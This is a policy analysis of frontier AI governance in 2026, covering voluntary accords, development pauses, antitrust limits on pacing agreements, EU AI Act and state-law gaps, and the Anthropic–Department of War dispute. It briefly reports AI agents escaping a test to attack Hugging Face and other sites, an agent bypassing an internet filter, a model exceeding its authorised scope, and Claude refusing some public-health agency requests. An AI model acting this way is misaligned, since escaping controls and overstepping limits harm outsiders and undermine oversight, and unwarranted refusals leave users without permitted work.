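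Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law might make sense at some point, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that they did not support doing so immediately.

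The original text set no deadlines either. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" for the board committees to meet and review compliance.

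The dates make the accord easier to check, since a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good. The companies set their own standards and choose their own auditors, and there is no agreed measure of how well the controls have to work, so a company could meet every deadline with a weak audit.

### Why companies stopped work in 2026

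The strongest evidence that companies will restrain themselves comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted valuable work without a legal order. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and some work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The reinforcement learning pause applied to work meant for deployment and lasted two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

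On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause on most work in which its most capable models use tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Within days the company was also reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributed the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic, which had had its own incidents, stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer.

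These decisions must have been expensive, and they are hard to explain on a cynical view of voluntary safety. But they mostly followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company and could expose it to investigations and lawsuits. A developer has good reason to stop a system that might attack someone else's network next week, but less reason when the danger is remote or would fall mainly on other people. Rivals did not pause in response, either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's wider pause.

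On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and closer alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It continued research on a smaller scale and said it would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough by January.

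Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can see when training begins, and that the company decides for itself when it is ready. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, where it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Because false statements to investors carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes the delay was real. The size of the delay is harder to judge because products Anthropic had already trained kept reaching customers. Mythos may be a better example of a sacrifice, since Amodei says Anthropic held it back from February to June, probably giving up much of a lead of several months.

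Within hours of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI should become, but OpenAI did not respond with a delay of its own. The proposal concerns the future and does not close the gap that a rival opens by postponing a training run now.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. He describes the shorter period as a first step, but the difference is also a rough measure of how much more a company will accept when its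 rivals have to accept it too.

### What rivals matched after "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) had argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which, as Infobae observed, lets other people check what Anthropic does but does not slow it down.

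OpenAI matched the first step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord and called it "a significant positive step". His positions are compatible because a company can accept audits without agreeing to slow development.

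Even the evaluators' access was narrower than promised. In September Amodei said they could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared for their trade secrets. The arrangement Anthropic then announced with METR is still unusually open. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its permission to publish.

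Keeping evaluators independent of AI developers is a separate difficulty. Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture and paying it directly for evaluations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and that their pay never depend on what they find. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

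Rivals quickly copied the step of admitting evaluators but left slowing down to negotiation, probably because a company gives up some privacy when it admits evaluators and part of its lead when it slows down. Evaluators may still help companies pace development, since Fudenberg and Koh found that two companies can restrain each other more easily when each can see the other's progress.

### Why competitors may not be free to agree

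In the United States, an agreement between AI developers to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts don't consider whether they did any good. Courts judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

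Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, in which case even a compelling safety reason would probably not save it. The rule of reason may help less than it seems to, because it weighs benefits to competition rather than to public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

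According to Holland & Knight, companies that promise each other to slow capability development are in a much weaker legal position than companies that jointly fund safety research and set their own timetables. But the second arrangement leaves each company with the same reason to hurry as before.

Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the executives' public replies on 12 September helped to form an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since US law generally allows a company to independently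 copy what a competitor does. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but neither he nor Musk named a speed or a date.

Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* notes that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies can legally slow down alone, which hurts them most and achieves least, but agreeing to slow down together, which could work best, exposes them to lawsuits.

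Existing antitrust exemptions are narrow. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial and suggests involving the government or asking Congress for a new exemption. Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Such a waiver would help with common tests and standards, but it might not cover an agreement on how fast to train models. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting to build confidence in its safety.

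Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have resisted the antitrust waiver because it could strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that keep competitors out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the accusation more bluntly. The suspicion is reasonable because the companies that want the waiver would profit from a pace of development that kept them ahead.

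Amodei regards legislation as the most effective way to slow development, since it would bind even companies that refuse to cooperate. Legislation would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies can obey the same statute without making agreements with each other.

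## Gaps in the law, and influence over how it is written

A statute applies only to the models, companies and places that its definitions cover. A developer can lawfully arrange its work to fall outside those definitions, or press legislators and courts to narrow them.

### Models in testing or internal use

The EU AI Act ties most of a model developer's duties to placing a model on the market, which means supplying it commercially in the EU. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of a test at OpenAI, so it was unclear whether the Act applied to their actions. Companies and lawyers were already unsure whether the Act covers models under development, as Bertuzzi reported in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (2025).

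OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also voluntarily handed over documents, which the Commission's AI Office judged insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had asked both companies and several Chinese companies for information (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

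Accounts differ on when the Commission sent its questions about the break-ins themselves. Bloomberg's sources said October, but Virkkunen told reporters they went out on 6 November, according to ECO. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had behaved this way.

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, as Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they start to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers disagree and hold that the Act covers only models already on the market.

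The lawyers' reading fits the text better. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to the server's owner. But leaving tests unregulated is reasonable only if they do not harm outsiders, so the Commission's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better. No court has decided between the two.

The Commission has other arguments. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, though that phrase would normally mean a deliberate trial, not an accident. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also ends once a company releases a model, so a company could not easily rely on it if the agents ran on a model already on sale.

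Internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model only within the company, raises a similar problem and can last much longer than a test. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). A developer could also keep its best model in-house permanently and use it to build better ones.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Part of the difficulty is that the Act treats models differently from AI systems, which combine models with other software. It covers systems that a company puts into service, which can include systems for its own use. For general-purpose models, the corresponding clause mentions only placing on the market, so a developer could argue that a model it never supplies to others is outside the Act. If a company gave its staff in Dublin a coding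 tool built on an unreleased model, it might have duties for the tool but not for the model. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Virkkunen says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, but this does not settle when the life cycle legally begins.

California's SB 53 addresses the gap explicitly by requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The EU could amend the AI Act in the same way, but a broad amendment would also burden researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish code and models with their papers may already fall under the Act, and lack the time, money and expertise to meet the same duties as Google or Meta. The EU could avoid most of this burden by limiting the new duty to large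 developers, as California does.

### Thresholds that a developer can stay below

Many laws apply to a model based on how much computation was used to train it. New York's RAISE Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 100,000 such chips would take about 12 days.

A company can sometimes stay below the compute threshold by choosing how to count. Suppose it uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The model is below the threshold if the law counts only training, but counting data generation as well brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and puts the model above it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that keep learning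 after release. Legislators can answer these questions, but two states may answer them differently, and regulators would have to audit training runs to check the totals.

The threshold can also become outdated without anyone trying to avoid it. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with the same threshold, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this kind do better when they have longer to think, but a training threshold does not count the computation they use while thinking. A developer can also run dozens of small models together, and the group may be more dangerous than any of them alone.

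A fixed threshold also covers too many models as computation gets cheaper. Models that are no longer near the frontier cross it, and regulators have to spend time on them. A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, but then developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. In their example, a law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The developer's duties could then cover its whole operation, including how it protects research secrets, guards against sabotage by staff and uses models internally. They compare this with banking, where products change constantly and regulators supervise the bank itself. Drug regulators, by contrast, can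 approve each product separately because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

This would close much of the gap for internal deployment, because a developer's duties would no longer depend on releasing anything. But a developer might divide its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one for some purposes, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be obvious. Their answer is convincing for a large American company that publishes accounts, but less so for a foreign developer whose spending the regulator cannot see.

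A more serious weakness is that the rule would miss developers behind the frontier. If a model that cost $50 million could help someone make a biological weapon, a law covering only the biggest spenders would not apply to its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They still think the largest developers need rules of their own, because new dangers are likely to appear in the most advanced systems first.

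Legislators can combine the two approaches, as New York did by adding a revenue test to its computation threshold. The revenue test spares small companies, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and keeps its models for its own research. A test based on spending would cover that laboratory, so it is the better choice if legislators are worried about internal deployment.

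### Leaving a market or declining a code

A company can keep a product out of a law's territory. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its main dispute with regulators was about using Europeans' personal data for training.

Moving offices or computers usually does less to help a developer avoid regulation than withholding a product, because New York's act and the EU AI Act both cover developers based elsewhere that supply the local market. Pistillo also examines the argument that the EU AI Act can apply to an internal system abroad if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

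These provisions prevent a developer from selling in a market while claiming to be elsewhere, but they do not affect a developer that gives up the market. The people who live there can still be harmed, because an agent in California can attack a server in Europe whether or not its developer has European customers. Punto Informatico reports that escaped agents attacked European sites as well as American and Australian ones.

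Declining to sign a code has a smaller effect. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last for the most advanced models. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised other parts, especially those on copyright, as harmful to innovation.

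In October 2026 Arab48 named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as examples of companies that had signed the code. Because the list only gave examples, the absence of Meta and xAI doesn't show whether either has since changed its position. Arab48 also stresses that the code is voluntary and doesn't replace the law. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties as one that signs, but must show in some other way that it meets them.

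Refusing the code therefore leaves a company free to argue that less demanding measures are enough. The regulator can remedy this by asking what those measures are, as the AI Office has begun to do with other companies. In August 2026 it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

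### The campaign against state laws

In the United States, the main dispute over AI legislation has been whether states should be allowed to write it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Trump administration then turned to measures that did not need a vote in Congress. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, could not repeal state AI laws, but it created a task force against them and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

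The administration also pressured state legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill and called the bill "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

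In Colorado, opponents of a state law got much of what they wanted without a court ruling. The state's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were probably not its only cause. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original act, and legislators had already postponed it once.

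In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law.

Meanwhile, members of the House of Representatives were working on a statute, which could override state laws far more securely. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

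The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with other sponsors on 23 July, was narrower. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with duties that depend on the developer's size. In exchange, Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate companies that use AI.

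Trahan's rewrite, which she outlined on 19 November, would make the federal rules a floor instead of a ceiling. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a floor would let a state require a report within three days, while a ceiling would not. With a floor, developers in a state that allows 30 days would still have to meet the 15-day federal deadline.

A federal floor removes most of what a developer could gain by lobbying Congress to weaken the strictest states' laws, because those laws would survive. It also leaves companies with different rules in different states, which is what the industry wanted to end. Courts may find it hard to decide which law is more protective if, for example, a state requires faster reports but weaker audits than federal law does. Trahan has not yet released the full text, so we don't know how the bill would settle such cases.

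### Objecting to a rule and evading it

Opponents of a rule may be right that it is badly designed, even if they may also want to escape it. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA points out that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. A company may be unable to obey both requirements, so complaining about them is not evasion. Keith reports that Schruers also worries about states defining AI products differently and says preemption "for its own sake" is not the objective.

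The industry's estimate of what state laws cost is less persuasive. CCIA calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects if businesses adopt AI faster, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but this count includes AI bills of every kind, not just the few that bind frontier developers.

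One way to tell whether an opponent objects to a rule's design or wants to avoid regulation is to ask what it would accept instead. A developer that wants one national audit in place of three state audits is objecting to duplication, while one that wants the state audits abolished without replacement is trying to avoid being audited. By this test, the original FRONTIER Act was a trade, because developers would have accepted federal duties for relief from state ones. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules for ten years when no federal law for frontier developers existed.

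Supporters of state laws also disagree about how much regulation should be federal. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders, while states deal with matters such as fraud and children's safety. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Butler's proposal would give companies much of the consistency they ask for, so their response would be good evidence of whether they object to rules that differ between states or to strict rules.

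### Campaign money and the November elections

Companies and investors can also influence future laws by helping to elect the people who write them. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants a single national standard, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A developer's political donation is therefore not in itself evidence that it wants weaker rules.

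The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats a majority in the House from January 2027. This makes Trahan's floor more likely to pass and another broad moratorium less likely. But any bill must also pass the Senate, and Trump can veto it. His administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with letting the strictest states go further. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, so the result is weak evidence of what they think about AI regulation.

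Fiefia's election suggests that a Republican who proposes AI rules can win office despite opposition from the White House. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He is now senator-elect and plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

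## Governments that shield or push their own developers

A government may leave its leading developers alone even without any lobbying, because it needs what they make. Any rule that slows them down then also harms the government's own interests, so the government may decide against the rule even when it has the power to impose it.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use frontier models for serious work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) reports that American security agencies use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for tasks such as intelligence analysis and simulation. Anthropic has reason to stress its own importance as a supplier, but replacing a supplier is slow. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to be cleared to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District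 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Governments also count on AI for growth. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In the United States, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the most any listing has raised, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. As more savers buy such shares, a rule that lowers a developer's value costs more voters money.

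A government can depend heavily on frontier AI without depending on any one company. If several suppliers are about equally good, it can punish one and buy from the others, but a rule that slows all of them hurts the government directly. This helps explain why the Trump administration has resisted binding rules for the industry while treating Anthropic harshly.

### The threat that a rival will win

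Developers can use a government's fear of a rival state as bargaining power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's prospects in its race with China. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg called in August 2026 for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

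A developer gives up nothing by warning that a rule would help China, whereas a car maker that threatens to move its factory abroad has to pay for the move if the government doesn't give in. Officials cannot easily check the developer's prediction, because the developer knows best how much a rule would slow it down. Even if the prediction is unlikely to come true, a small chance of losing to a hostile state may worry a government more than the harm the rule would prevent.

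The argument is sound only if several things are true at once:

- The rule slows the developer enough to change which country is ahead.
- The rival can use the extra time, and would not slow down as well.
- Coming first brings an advantage that the loser cannot later recover.
- Losing would do more harm than the rule would prevent.
- The government has no cheaper way to protect its lead, such as restricting the rival's access to chips.

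Few rules meet the first condition. Reporting incidents within 15 days takes some staff time but hardly delays training, and paying for copyrighted books is mainly an expense rather than a delay. A rule requiring a long pause in training could meet the condition. Some rules even protect a lead. If a rival can steal a model's weights, faster development helps the rival too, so a government worried about China has a strong reason to make its developers guard their weights better.

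### Exemptions for military and national-security uses

Governments also shield military AI by leaving it out of their laws. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as a more suitable framework for military AI.

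The word "exclusively" matters for products with both civil and military users. According to the preamble, a company that sells the same system to hospitals and to an army has to comply with the Act, but the army's own use is exempt. If the army later lends a purely military system to the police, the Act covers the police's use. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU therefore still has its duties for that model if a defence ministry also buys it.

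A separate military version is harder to classify. Anthropic makes one, called Claude Gov, for American security agencies. Its monitoring tool gives requests a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. If a developer supplied such a version only to European defence ministries, that version would probably fall outside the Act, although the civilian version would not. The version with the fewest safeguards and some of the most dangerous uses would then have the least civilian oversight.

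The case for these exemptions is that outside inspectors could expose military secrets, and that armed forces have their own reasons to check what they buy. The US Department of Defense and its cloud providers, for example, test each new Claude model before approving it. But armed forces mainly check whether a system works for their own purposes, and may be less concerned about the people their operations put at risk.

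Other rules have similar gaps for military and national security uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence or require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The White House's April 2025 rules on how federal agencies use AI exempt national security systems. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model supplied only to the army.

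### Anthropic's two restrictions

Where no law specifically regulates military AI, the developer's terms of use may be the only written limits beyond general law. Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed it to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with both restrictions in place.

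That autumn Anthropic and the Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency that kept a promise to follow the law could still use AI to piece together someone's private life from records it can lawfully obtain one at a time.

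Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. But he also said the Department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Department, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Both sides said they opposed these uses, so they mainly disagreed about who should decide.

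Both the government and its supplier have a reasonable point. A commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. But a supplier knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and governments sometimes interpret the law in their own favor when they judge their own conduct.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to provide what national security requires.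 The two measures seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic said the Department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two restrictions, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the armed forces. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours.

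### Two statutes and two courts

The Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two different statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close". Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation and both February directives, as A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026) explains. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April. It gave more weight to the Department's freedom to obtain AI during an active military conflict than to one company's possible financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

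In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Department had given its reasons in a four-page memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the risks. The Department also warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but Lin found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. Meanwhile, officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic, and in April the White House discussed working with it on Mythos. Lin stressed that the Department could choose another supplier, but she objected to penalties that went much further than that.

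On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into Claude, so a defence system that relied on the model might not respond when needed. He also rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

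The courts could disagree partly because the statutes differ. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the statute in its case, covers a supplier that is merely unreliable. The court did not dispute Lin's view that the statute in her case requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none.

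Lin and the D.C. Circuit also read similar evidence differently. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, a public health agency. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied. The D.C. Circuit treated refusals at one agency, apparently the same one, as evidence that Claude might fail during an operation. This seems a weak reason to exclude Claude Gov, which has different safeguards. The concern about future models is stronger, because Anthropic controls how it trains them.

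Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the statute for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20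 November.

Meanwhile, the Department can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once" to create legal risks for contractors that use Anthropic's models.

### The price of keeping a restriction

In this dispute, a government penalised a developer for keeping restrictions that the developer considered necessary for safety, whereas enforcement is usually pictured as a government pressing a developer to be more careful. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures had taken effect, it would have lost billions of dollars of 2026 revenue, and between half and all of its business with defence contractors and similar customers. These were the company's own figures, but the government offered the court no evidence against them.

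Anthropic could afford to refuse, and investors still bought its shares in record amounts. A developer that earned most of its income from the armed forces would probably have given in. Even a rich developer may hesitate to add a restriction if it expects to lose government work to a rival without one.

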